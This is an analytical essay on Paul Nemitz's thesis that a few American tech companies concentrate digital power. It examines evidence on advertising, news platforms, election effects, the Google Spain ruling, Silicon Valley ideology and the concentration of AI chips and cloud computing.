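# Paul Nemitz on the concentration of digital power in big technology companies

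## Nemitz's account of digital power, and the case of Google, Facebook and the press

Paul Nemitz is a German lawyer and a retired official of the European Commission, the EU's executive. He argues that a few American technology companies have money and personal data while also controlling public debate and the development of AI. He calls this digital power concentration and regards it as a threat to democratic self-government. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, that he spent 30 years at the Commission and was lead director for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on the use of personal data. He now teaches at the College of Europe in Bruges.

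*Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Nemitz, 2018) states the argument most concisely. *The Human Imperative* (Nemitz and Pfeffer, 2023), written with the journalist and philosopher Matthias Pfeffer, expands it into a book, first published in German in 2020. *The Open Future and Its Enemies* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026), with the computer scientist Jürgen Pfeffer as third author, extends it to the second Trump presidency. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a social-democratic foundation in Brussels, published the 2026 book. All three texts are advocacy as well as analysis, and Nemitz, their main author, helped write some of the law they defend.

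### Four sources of power, then eight

The 2018 paper is about Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, called GAFAM in the later books. It traces their power to four sources.

The first source of power in Nemitz's account is money, which the five companies can use to lobby and to buy promising start-ups before they grow into rivals. He is at least as interested in the influence the companies gain by funding work in politics, science, journalism and business, fields that traditionally keep some distance from one another. Their funding, which extends from university research to journalism schools, helps them learn about these fields and win sympathy among people who would otherwise be their critics.

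Nemitz next points to the companies' control over the infrastructure of public debate. Citizens increasingly get political information through the companies' services, so candidates have to use those services to reach them.

The third source is profiling, which combines data about a person to infer traits and to predict or influence behaviour. The companies watch what people do online and offline, and charge advertisers and election campaigns to use what they infer. Nemitz writes that they know more about us than we do ourselves. He supports this mostly with press coverage, and also cites a tweet in which Facebook's head of AI research said the company made about 200 trillion predictions a day. That figure doesn't show how often the predictions are right.

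The last source of power is dominance in turning AI research into products. The companies do the expensive part, building research results into a working commercial service, in private, with budgets larger than many countries' public spending on similar work. The knowledge can look more open than it is because they publish some of their basic research.

Nemitz insists that the four "must be seen together". He asserts this more than he argues for it, but Google's history illustrates the idea. Its advertising business gave it the means to buy YouTube in 2006. People came to follow politics on YouTube, and Google learns more about them from what they watch. Their viewing records help to train the AI that picks the next video, and better picks keep people watching, which brings in more advertising money. AI recommendation engines are increasing the time people spend on platforms, the advertising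 analyst Brian Wieser says in Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026). The biggest sellers of advertising are probably using that income to pay for their AI development, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Revenue Stands To Grow By 8.9% This Year* (2026). A regulator who looks only at market shares, or only at personal data, will see only part of this cycle.

The circle fits Google very well, Facebook fairly well, and Apple, which mainly sells devices, much less well. Nemitz doesn't distinguish the five companies by how much of each power they hold, and he says little about the competition among them. Part of the concentrated power he describes is therefore the combined power of rivals. This weakens the claim that the concentration is unprecedented, but it leaves the case against Google mostly intact.

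In their book, Nemitz and Pfeffer expand the four sources of power to eight. They keep wealth, profiles, control of the electronic public sphere and dominance in AI integration. They also list political influence and the habit of buying, imitating or displacing rivals, which the paper had mostly treated as uses of money. The first new source is network effects combined with lock-in, where a service gains value as more people join it and is so hard to leave that even unhappy users stay. The second is ideology, specifically a belief that technology can solve everything.

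Lock-in is the more important addition. The 2018 list explains how a company becomes powerful, but it doesn't explain very well why users stay when the company behaves badly. A voter who dislikes Facebook can close her account, but her friends, her football club and her local candidate will still be there.

### Advertising and the decline of newspapers

In the passage on public debate, Nemitz does not separate three claims that need different kinds of evidence. He says that platforms are draining money from journalism, that no candidate can do without the platforms, and that they are "decisive for elections".

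The claim about money has the clearest mechanism. Newspapers used to sell their readers' attention to advertisers and use the proceeds to pay for reporting. In the United States, advertising long brought in between 60% and 80% of newspapers' revenue. A company with profiles can show ads to the people likely to buy, wherever they are reading, which is a better offer than a page in the paper. Advertisers can then reach a newspaper's readers without paying the newspaper. The newspaper's income falls and it employs fewer reporters. Its remaining traffic also comes to depend on the same companies that took its advertisers.

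Nemitz wrote in 2018 that Google and Facebook were taking more than 80% of the new advertising revenue that had previously supported a privately financed press. His footnote cites two articles, but neither measured that share.

One was a *Financial Times* story about a forecast by GroupM, a media-buying agency that now trades as WPP Media. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Google and Facebook dominance forecast to rise*, GroupM expected the two companies to attract 84% of spending on digital advertising outside China in 2017, out of a total of around $100 billion. That share covers existing as well as new digital spending, but excludes print and television. The other was AdExchanger's *Digital Ad Market Soars To $88 Billion*, which reported an estimate by Wieser that the two companies had taken 90% of the growth in digital advertising in 2017. AdExchanger described the market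 as global, but MarTech's *IAB says digital ad revenues up 21% to $88B in 2017* makes clear that Wieser meant the United States, and that he warned of "a lot of assumptions" behind the estimate.

Neither number measures how much money moved from newspapers to platforms. The industry report that Wieser was commenting on attributed much of the growth to small businesses using self-service tools and to online start-ups selling directly to consumers. Many of these would probably never have bought a newspaper advertisement. When Nemitz restated the four sources in FEPS's *No reason for AI and GAFAM to escape democratic oversight* (2019), he left the figure out.

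GroupM also forecast a figure that would have served Nemitz's argument better. It expected Google and Facebook to take 186% of the growth in digital advertising in 2017, according to AdNews' *GroupM report reveals 'exceedingly bad news' for publisher ecosystem*. A share above 100% means that everybody else's digital income was shrinking, including that of newspapers which had moved online to escape the fall in print. The figure is hard to take literally, though, because WPP Media (2017) expected digital advertising outside China to grow by 10.6% that year. If the 186% refers to the same market, all other sellers together would have lost about a third of their digital advertising income in twelve months. Some of that loss probably comes from mismatched data.

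The concentration has continued since then. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) predicts that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon will take 57.6% of all advertising revenue outside China in 2026. Axios reports that their share was 43.8% five years earlier. The research firm WARC gives similar figures, 56.1% for 2025 and a forecast of 58% for 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tech giants take almost all additional advertising revenue* (2025). These shares are lower than the 84% of 2017 because they cover a wider market that also includes television, print and posters. They would be lower still without Amazon, which the 2017 figure left out. The world's ten largest sellers of advertising no longer include any traditional media owners, but five of the ten are now Chinese, so the GAFAM companies are not the only large sellers. Peers, in *The 10 Biggest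 Ad Firms Now Include Five From China*, describes the change without Nemitz's alarm, saying that advertising used to subsidise news and entertainment and is now more of a subsidy for online services.

It is harder to say how much of the decline of newspapers follows from this. Nemitz calls the two companies a major cause but not the only one, which seems right. Newspapers also lost their classified advertisements to specialist websites, and they have been losing readers for other reasons. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), a survey of 48 markets, found that the share of people who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen by 13 percentage points since 2021. Among 18- to 24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the previous week, 56% had never read one regularly. Subscriptions are not making up for these losses either.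 In the 20 countries where the institute tracks payment, 17% of people pay for online news, the same as a year before. A law that returned some advertising revenue to publishers would help them pay reporters, but it would not bring these readers back.

### News on platforms, and candidates who need them

Nemitz wrote in 2018 that the companies' services were increasingly becoming "the only or main source of political information", especially for the young. The Reuters Institute's 2026 figures, which cover 48 markets, support the trend he described, though only a minority of people overall use such services as their main source of news. The institute found that 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, which puts these ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own websites and apps (51%) for the first time. These networks are the main source for 30% of people, up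 from 22% five years earlier, and the only source for 12%, twice the share in 2020. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% name social media, video networks or AI chatbots as their main source.

The platforms took the lead mostly because television and news sites lost reach. In 2021 television was at 64%, news sites at 63%, and social and video networks at 56%, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026). Since then, television and news sites have each fallen by about 12 points, while the platforms have slipped a little. Much of what people see on a platform still comes from an established newsroom, but the platform decides whether the story reaches anyone.

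American data show a similar mix. In August 2026, 59% of US adults got news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). Facebook (40%) and Google's YouTube (34%) were far ahead of the rest. TikTok, which belongs to none of Nemitz's five companies, rose from 3% in 2020 to 20%. People depend less on social media when they want to learn more about a breaking story. In a 2025 Pew survey reported in PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026), 36% said they go first to a news organisation they prefer, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. Most searches go through Google, so people who start with a search engine mostly rely on one of the five companies too.

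Publishers are directly exposed to this kind of control because they have little say over how Google presents its results. The Reuters Institute cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that traffic from ordinary Google search to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third. Many in the industry suspect Google's AI-written answers are the cause, since readers who find an answer on the results page may not click through to a site.

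Candidates depend on Facebook and YouTube because their audience is there. A party that left on principle would leave those voters to its opponents, so each party stays as long as the others do. This would hold even if online campaigning persuaded hardly anybody, because no party can risk being the only one to leave to find out. Some politicians now skip the press entirely. The former Polish president Andrzej Duda launched his own series on Kanał Zero, a YouTube news channel with 2.2 million subscribers.

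Nemitz's claim that no candidate "can afford not to rely on their services" is still too strong for paid advertising. In autumn 2025 Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, blaming new EU transparency rules, and parties kept campaigning there through ordinary posts and videos. But the withdrawal is better evidence of dependence than anything in the 2018 paper, because two companies in California chose to close a campaign channel across the whole EU and the parties that used it had no say.

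### Whether platforms change votes

Nemitz cites Cambridge Analytica as his example of power over elections. The British consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users and offered to target voters by personality. He called the scandal "the latest wake-up call" and counted it among the internet's catastrophes for democracy.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017. In an interim report, the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, conceded that "we may never know" whether anyone had been influenced to vote a certain way, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). Denham gave Parliament the final results in a letter of 2 October 2020. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had not been significantly involved in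 the 2016 Brexit referendum, according to Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO*. It described the company's methods as "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology", as quoted in the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020).

That headline goes too far. During its investigation, the ICO found breaches of the law and fined Facebook and two pro-Brexit campaign groups, Leave.EU and Vote Leave. A former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had been promised a report objected in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was narrow. It mostly answered questions about a different firm, Aggregate IQ, and left out newer evidence, such as a Channel 4 News report that the 2016 Trump campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting. The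 ICO was enforcing data law and never set out to measure how the messages affected voters.

The affair is therefore good evidence that Facebook failed to protect its users' data, but it does little to show that anyone changed their vote. The letter can still be read as supporting Nemitz. If the firm's methods were ordinary, any campaign with a budget can buy something similar, and the concern should be the everyday advertising system rather than one rogue consultancy.

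Experiments provide more direct evidence. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what large numbers of consenting users saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2023, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months, in samples of more than 20,000 people each on Facebook and Instagram. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Nature* the same year, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no effect on attitudes. In a 2024 paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues described paying some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald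 Trump, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold the team had set in advance.

These results count against the idea that a feed can steer a voter within a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about what fifteen years of such feeds do to a country, since everyone around the participants kept using the platforms as before. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had adjusted its ranking around the election to show less untrustworthy news, so the feed the study used as its normal comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

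A later experiment did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that re-sorted people's own feeds on X. The extension looked for posts with any of eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, such as animosity towards the other party, and moved them up or down. It left the feeds of a control group unchanged. The 1,256 participants used it for ten days in July and August 2024, a period in which Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the race. People who saw less of the hostile content rated the opposing party a little over 2 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of it rated the party less warmly by a similar amount. The team compares the shift to about three years of change in how Americans feel about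 the other side.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased content from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi's team changed one factor and held the rest constant. But they measured warmth towards a party, which is not the same as how people vote. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and the summer of 2024 was not a typical period. The experiment also shows what a ranking could do if someone tuned it for hostility, but not that X had done so.

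That difference may matter less for Nemitz's purposes than for a political scientist's. Constitutional lawyers usually object to unchecked power before anyone has abused it, and a company that can shift the mood of millions by re-sorting their posts has such power even if it never uses it on purpose. A 2-point effect does not support the word "decisive", but on this view it is enough to justify oversight.

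Technology companies also have some control over who can study their platforms. The 2020 studies needed Meta's cooperation, and Meta could change the ranking while the studies were running. Piccardi's team did not need X's cooperation, because the extension did its sorting in the participant's own browser. This method doesn't work inside phone apps, where people do much of their scrolling, so outsiders still largely depend on the company for access there.

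## Silicon Valley ideology and the law: the Google Spain case

Nemitz thinks the companies' power is more dangerous because the people who built it came to treat law as optional. He traces this attitude from the youth movement of the 1960s to the teaching of modern business schools. His main evidence from the courts is Google Spain, a case about two old newspaper notices.

### From the counterculture to disruption

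In Nemitz's account, part of the 1960s movement wanted to free individuals by decentralising power, away from politics run from Washington and computing run on IBM's mainframes. The personal computer seemed to make this possible, and Apple sold the Macintosh in 1984 as a machine for rebels. In 1995 the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that this hope had merged with free-market economics to form what they called the Californian ideology. Its followers believed that technology would make people free as long as governments did not interfere.

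John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, wrote the best-known statement of this view in February 1996. In his *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, he told governments that they had "no sovereignty" online. Nemitz considers it no coincidence that Barlow presented it at the World Economic Forum, among business leaders. The American lawyers David Johnson and David Post were more careful. They thought national law should defer to the rules that users of an online space made for themselves, unless those rules violated the vital interests of outsiders.

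The last step is "disruption", a term Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School used for cheap newcomers that displace established firms. Nemitz argues that business schools taught the idea so widely that it came to justify disrupting the law as well. People often quote Facebook's early motto, "move fast and break things", as proof of this attitude, but Nemitz prefers to quote the engineers' saying that it is better to ask forgiveness than permission.

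This history is suggestive, but Nemitz shows only that the ideas resemble one another, not that any executive acted on them. Barlow was protesting against a particular American law, the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to show minors "indecent" material online. The US Supreme Court struck down its main provisions a year later. Christensen was writing about markets, and Facebook's motto was an instruction to programmers to release code before it was perfect. David Hudson, a writer on internet culture, broadly agreed with Barbrook and Cameron but objected that they had mistaken the views of *Wired* magazine for those of a whole industry.

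### A debt notice from 1998

In January and March 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices that named Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction over unpaid social security debts. In March 2010 he complained to Spain's data-protection agency that a Google search for his name still returned links to those pages, although he said he had settled the matter long before. The agency let the newspaper keep its pages, because the labour ministry had required the notices to attract bidders, but ordered Google to remove the links. Google sued, and the Spanish court asked the EU's highest court to interpret the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the law that preceded the GDPR.

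Google denied that EU law covered its search engine, arguing that the American parent company did all the processing and the Spanish subsidiary only helped to sell advertising. It also denied that it was "processing" personal data in the legal sense, because its software indexed everything on the web without picking out the personal parts. Google said that, even if this was processing, the company was not the "controller", the party responsible under the directive, because it neither knew about nor controlled the data on other people's pages. It argued that Costeja González should take his complaint to the publisher.

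The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), rejected all of this. On territory, it reasoned that advertising made the search engine profitable and the search engine gave the advertising somewhere to appear. It concluded that the Spanish sales office and the American search engine were "inextricably linked", so EU law applied. This reasoning is close to Nemitz's point that money and data have to be seen together.

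The directive's definition of processing includes collecting, storing, organising and disclosing data. The Court found that a search engine does all of these, and that it doesn't matter that it leaves the data unaltered. Google was the controller because it decided why and how to run the service. The Court added that a search for someone's name produces a structured overview of that person's life that would otherwise be hard to put together. Google may therefore have to remove a link even when the page behind it is lawful and true. The duty covers only searches for the person's name, and the public's interest can outweigh it, for example if the person has a role in public life.

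### How much contempt for law was there?

Nemitz interprets Google's defence as making two larger claims, that answers from Californian servers fall under Californian law alone and that automation frees a company from responsibility. Neither is quite what Google argued. Google kept the location of its servers secret, and its argument about territory depended on which company processed the data. It also said that it had no control over the data on other people's pages, which is different from saying that it had no control over its own algorithm.

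Google's position also had respectable support, so it is poor evidence of contempt for law. Niilo Jääskinen, the Advocate General who advised the Court, agreed with Costeja González in June 2013 that EU law covered Google. But he thought Google was not normally the controller of data on other people's websites, and he found no general right to be forgotten in the directive. The Greek government sided with Google on several points. Even the European Commission, Nemitz's employer, agreed with Google that a person could not have a link removed merely because he wished to be forgotten.

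Nemitz and Pfeffer nevertheless place the case in a part of their book on how the companies undermine law and democracy, under the heading "Permanent fight against laws in court". But under the rule of law, people who think a regulator has got the law wrong are supposed to go to court. The objection to Google has to be about the ruling it wanted. Nemitz's criticism is stronger here, because if Google had won, Europeans would have had no data-protection claim against the company that had made the old notices so easy to find. Even Johnson and Post might have objected to that, since Costeja González could suffer from Google's results without using Google, which made him the kind of outsider whose interests they meant to protect.

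Some critics of the ruling don't share Google's interests. In *Google Spain v. Gonzáles*, a commentary first published in the year of the judgment, Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) argue that the Court paid too little attention to freedom of expression. They also doubt that a search company is the right body to weigh that freedom against privacy. In *Data Privacy and Dignitary Privacy*, the American constitutional lawyer Robert Post (2018) argues that the Court analysed both privacy and freedom of expression badly. He compares Google to the newspapers that once made a national public possible, and thinks the Court overlooked Google's part in sustaining public debate.

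These criticisms are awkward for Nemitz because they rest on his own concern with democracy. People who want a link removed apply to Google first, and a regulator or judge usually gets involved only if Google refuses. The ruling he welcomes as the return of the law has therefore given Google the first decision on what Europeans can find under one another's names. However, Google was already deciding much of this through its ranking, and people can now appeal.

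The territorial question came back in 2019. The French data-protection authority had fined Google 100,000 euros for refusing to remove links from its sites worldwide. The Court held that EU law required Google to remove the links from its sites for all member states, and to prevent or seriously discourage users there from getting around the removal. EU law did not require removal elsewhere, but national authorities could still order it. The decision partly addressed a complaint by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, whose *Canadian Google crackdown illustrates need to protect free speech online* called the right to be forgotten "jurisdiction creep".

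The French case also counts against Nemitz's view that Google wanted a single global regime, presumably under American law, because Google argued there that the rules should differ from one territory to another. Each of Google's two positions would have left it with fewer links to remove.

### A precedent for AI

Nemitz values the judgment mainly for what it implies about AI. He calls it the leading case against attempts to separate an automated system from the responsibility of those who create it and put it to commercial use. He speculates that Google hoped for a precedent that would protect it from liability for what autonomous AI might one day do.

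The Court's reasoning partly supports him. If a company is responsible because it decided to run a system and chose how, it makes no difference that no employee ever looked at the data, or that the system learned without human instruction. But the Court was interpreting a data-protection law, so its judgment doesn't settle who is liable when an AI system gives bad advice about a boiler, where there may be no personal data.

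In 2026, a German court considered a related question in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google again presented itself as an intermediary passing on what others had published. The court held that a text newly composed from several sources is Google's own statement, whereas the original author is responsible for the content in an ordinary list of links. The ruling supports Nemitz's conclusion on different grounds, since the Court of Justice had imposed duties on Google for the list of links itself.

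The German ruling may still be overturned, but Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) gives a good economic reason to hope that it stands. If employers could disclaim responsibility for an AI's mistakes but not a person's, they would have one more reason to replace the person. In his 2018 paper, Nemitz suggested that whatever is illegal for a human being should also be illegal for an AI, leaving aside intent and negligence. That rule would remove the employers' incentive to use AI to avoid responsibility.

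### WhatsApp, Uber, Apple and Google Books

Nemitz's other examples vary in strength, and the Facebook case supports him best. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably and automatically match users' accounts on the two services. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined the company 110 million euros in 2017, less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and left the merger in place.

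Uber said it merely connected drivers with passengers. The Court of Justice decided in December 2017 that Uber provided a transport service, so member states could require it to hold licences.

In 2016, the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to 13 billion euros in unpaid tax from Apple. A lower EU court annulled the order in 2020, and the Court of Justice reinstated it in 2024. Nemitz describes Apple's tax arrangement as tricking the tax system, but the Irish tax authorities had approved it and Ireland fought the case on Apple's side.

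Google Books supports his argument least. Google scanned millions of library books without asking their authors, who sued. A US appeals court ruled in 2015 that making the books searchable and showing short extracts was fair use, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. A Paris court had ruled against Google in 2009 under French law, which has no general fair use exception.

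Only Facebook misled a regulator. The other three cases were disputes about what the law required, and Google won the American one. Still, a company that acts first and litigates later can keep operating in the meantime. Uber was in many European cities before the Court decided what kind of company it was. Money, which Nemitz lists among the sources of power, helps make this possible. A small taxi firm could not have paid for years of lawsuits that it might lose.

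### The Dark Enlightenment

By 2026 the argument has a different target, the Dark Enlightenment, to which Pfeffer and colleagues devote a chapter. This anti-democratic current is associated with the American programmer Curtis Yarvin and the British philosopher Nick Land. In 2008 Yarvin, who began publishing under the name Mencius Moldbug, described the media and science as a "cathedral" that shapes public opinion and suppresses other views. He wanted a chief executive to rule the state as a monarch. Citizens could leave, as customers can, but they would have no vote. Land supplied the movement's name and a theory in which capitalism merges with AI and eventually becomes independent of human beings.

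Investors connect these ideas to Silicon Valley. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible", and Land built on the remark. Thiel and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen invested in a company Yarvin co-founded. Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* compares societies to sharks, which must grow or die, and Pfeffer and colleagues read this as social Darwinism.

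They see the same ideas at work in President Trump's second administration. Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, removed 260,000 government employees by their estimate, and immigration agents use Palantir's software to find people to deport. They conclude that Yarvin's plan "has largely worked".

Barlow wanted governments to leave the internet alone, whereas Yarvin wants a ruler with almost unlimited power, and Palantir's first customers were government agencies. Pfeffer and colleagues try to connect these positions through libertarianism, which they say carried techno-utopian ideas into politics. Their evidence that these people had contact with each other is good, but their evidence of influence is much weaker, since a president who dislikes civil servants could dismiss them without having read Yarvin.

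Their list of hostile ideologies is also very wide. It includes Catholic integralism, which would put the state under the Church's authority, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Under effective altruism they mention Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has since become one of the industry's most prominent advocates of binding AI law.

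### Belief or profit

Nemitz himself often attributes the companies' conduct to the pursuit of profit. He told Hendrix that these men "only think about enriching themselves", and he repeated the journalist Kara Swisher's remark that it is capitalism after all. Pfeffer and colleagues similarly argue that Thiel's essay on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which presents them as exposing the weakness of liberal societies, suited his interests because his company was selling data analysis to the security services.

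If profit is enough to explain the conduct, the Californian ideology explains less of it. Nemitz's 2018 paper gives two good examples of companies resisting or breaking rules without being influenced by the counterculture: carmakers fought compulsory seat belts, and Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. The ideology probably had more effect on legislators than on executives. A company sounds less selfish, and may get a hearing, if it says a law would break the internet rather than reduce its profits. Pfeffer and colleagues claim that cyberlibertarian ideas held off regulation for decades, which is easier to believe than that these ideas made companies dislike rules.

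Technology leaders also disagree about regulation. Pfeffer and colleagues say Thiel portrays those who would restrain technology as the Antichrist. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training runs. In September, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported his call for a slowdown. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has shaped the rules to its own advantage, often to keep out smaller rivals.

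Nemitz had anticipated this complaint in 2018, when Microsoft was already calling for AI laws. He wrote that dominant companies are better placed than others to influence the content of a law, and can use the law to restrain new competitors. Unlike Sacks, he didn't think this was a reason to do without the law, because a properly enforced one would bind the dominant companies too.

He is equally sceptical of OpenAI's 2026 paper on industrial policy, which often mentions democracy. He told Hendrix that he saw it as a sign of "a certain repositioning" by companies preparing for the end of Trump's presidency. He may well be right, but changing their language to suit the next government would make them opportunists rather than followers of Yarvin.

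His reading also makes the charge hard to refute, because he treats a company's resistance to a law as contempt and its support as tactics. It would be fairer to judge a company by what it does after it loses. Google put a removal request form online within weeks of the 2014 judgment, but for almost two years it removed links only from its European sites, so anyone in Madrid could find them again by switching to google.com.

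## ChatGPT and the cloud: does AI concentrate power further?

In 2018 Nemitz predicted that AI would strengthen the five internet giants where they were already active and help them enter new fields. He reasoned that they already dominated profiling and the handling of information online, and that AI would make them better at both. He named the cloud and profiling as their main tools of centralisation, but explained only profiling at length.

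ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fits about half of this prediction. OpenAI was not one of the five companies, had no great store of user profiles, and trained its models largely on text from the open web. But it needed enormous computing power to train them, which it got from Microsoft, so the cloud mattered more than the profiles.

In their 2026 book, Pfeffer and colleagues base the argument on how the systems are built. The World Wide Web began as a decentralised network, and power over it became concentrated later, through cloud services, social networks and search. They write that AI like ChatGPT "was designed as a centralised system from the outset". In 1995 anyone with a cheap computer could run a website, whereas ChatGPT runs in data centres that OpenAI mostly rents, and OpenAI can change it for everybody overnight.

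This is true of the service but not of the technology. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. Training a leading model is much harder to decentralise because of its cost, which contributes more to centralisation than the technology's design does. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

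### From chips to chatbots

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models with their training data, and the applications that people use.

AI chips can do a very large number of calculations at once. Developers need them to train a model and to run it whenever it answers a question. Nvidia, the leading designer, has its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, and neither company is on Nemitz's list.

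Nvidia's strength comes partly from CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. CUDA works only with Nvidia chips, and Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers were using it. Suppose a university laboratory has written its programs in CUDA for ten years, and a rival offers it an equally fast chip for two thirds of the price. To switch, the laboratory would have to rewrite and retest its code and give up the tools others have built for CUDA, so it may well decide the saving isn't worth the trouble. The rival then sells fewer chips and fewer programmers learn to use them, which gives the next laboratory even more reason to stay with Nvidia. Intel's OneAPI and the open-source Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, are meant to make switching easier.

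The giants can escape this lock-in because they can afford to design their own chips. Google has computing power equal to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, almost 4 million of it from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia also needs the giants, since its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI. University laboratories therefore depend on CUDA much more than Google does.

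Most developers rent their chips through the cloud, and ownership of those chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nemitz's list has the same companies, except with Apple instead of Oracle. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power that they rent abroad.

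The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Computing power used | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
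| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Parent company |

Together, the five used roughly 6 million of the world's approximately 20 million H100 equivalents. Cloud customers and the giants' other products use much of the rest.

The cloud companies have also invested in the developers. By January 2025 Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic, according to press reports that the FTC staff collected. In return the developers promised to spend billions on their investors' clouds, including at least $4 billion from Anthropic to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. The staff call this circular spending. An investor that gets much of its money back as cloud revenue takes less risk than an ordinary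 venture capitalist. One cloud company noted internally that it could use or resell the equipment if its partner ran out of money.

The contracts also gave the investors influence and information. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. According to the FTC staff's summary, the cloud companies saw confidential technical plans and customer figures, which one of them described as a "multi-year crystal ball". They could use this information to build competing models. A cloud company employee complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips, which suggests that smaller developers waited longer for theirs.

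In an FTC press release, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Her staff were more cautious. They studied three partnerships, using documents from before October 2024, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The UK's competition authority looked into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both cases.

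Pfeffer and colleagues write that the large technology companies provide 33% of the capital spent on AI development and 67% of the capital spent on generative AI, which produces text, images and the like. They give no source. The same percentages appear in a 2025 paper by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti for the Bank for International Settlements, but there they are shares of the money that AI firms raised from investors in 2023. That measure leaves out what Google and Meta spend on their own research, and a few huge deals like Microsoft's with OpenAI can dominate a single year. The figures are good evidence that start-ups needed these companies' money in 2023, but they don't measure who pays for AI as a whole.

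The book also puts ChatGPT's share of the consumer chatbot market in 2025 at more than 80%. That was plausible in the middle of the year, but by at least one measure the share has since fallen. Similarweb, which counts visits to chatbot websites, put ChatGPT at about 87% in January 2025 and about 65% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to more than 20%. These counts miss phone apps and chatbots inside other products. Even so, most of what ChatGPT lost seems to have gone to Google, which can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine or an Android phone. Nemitz predicted this kind of move into new fields.

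### Does Microsoft own OpenAI?

Pfeffer and colleagues are wrong to write that Microsoft "effectively owns OpenAI", and the claim was already wrong when the book came out. OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company after a restructuring. A nonprofit foundation still controls OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

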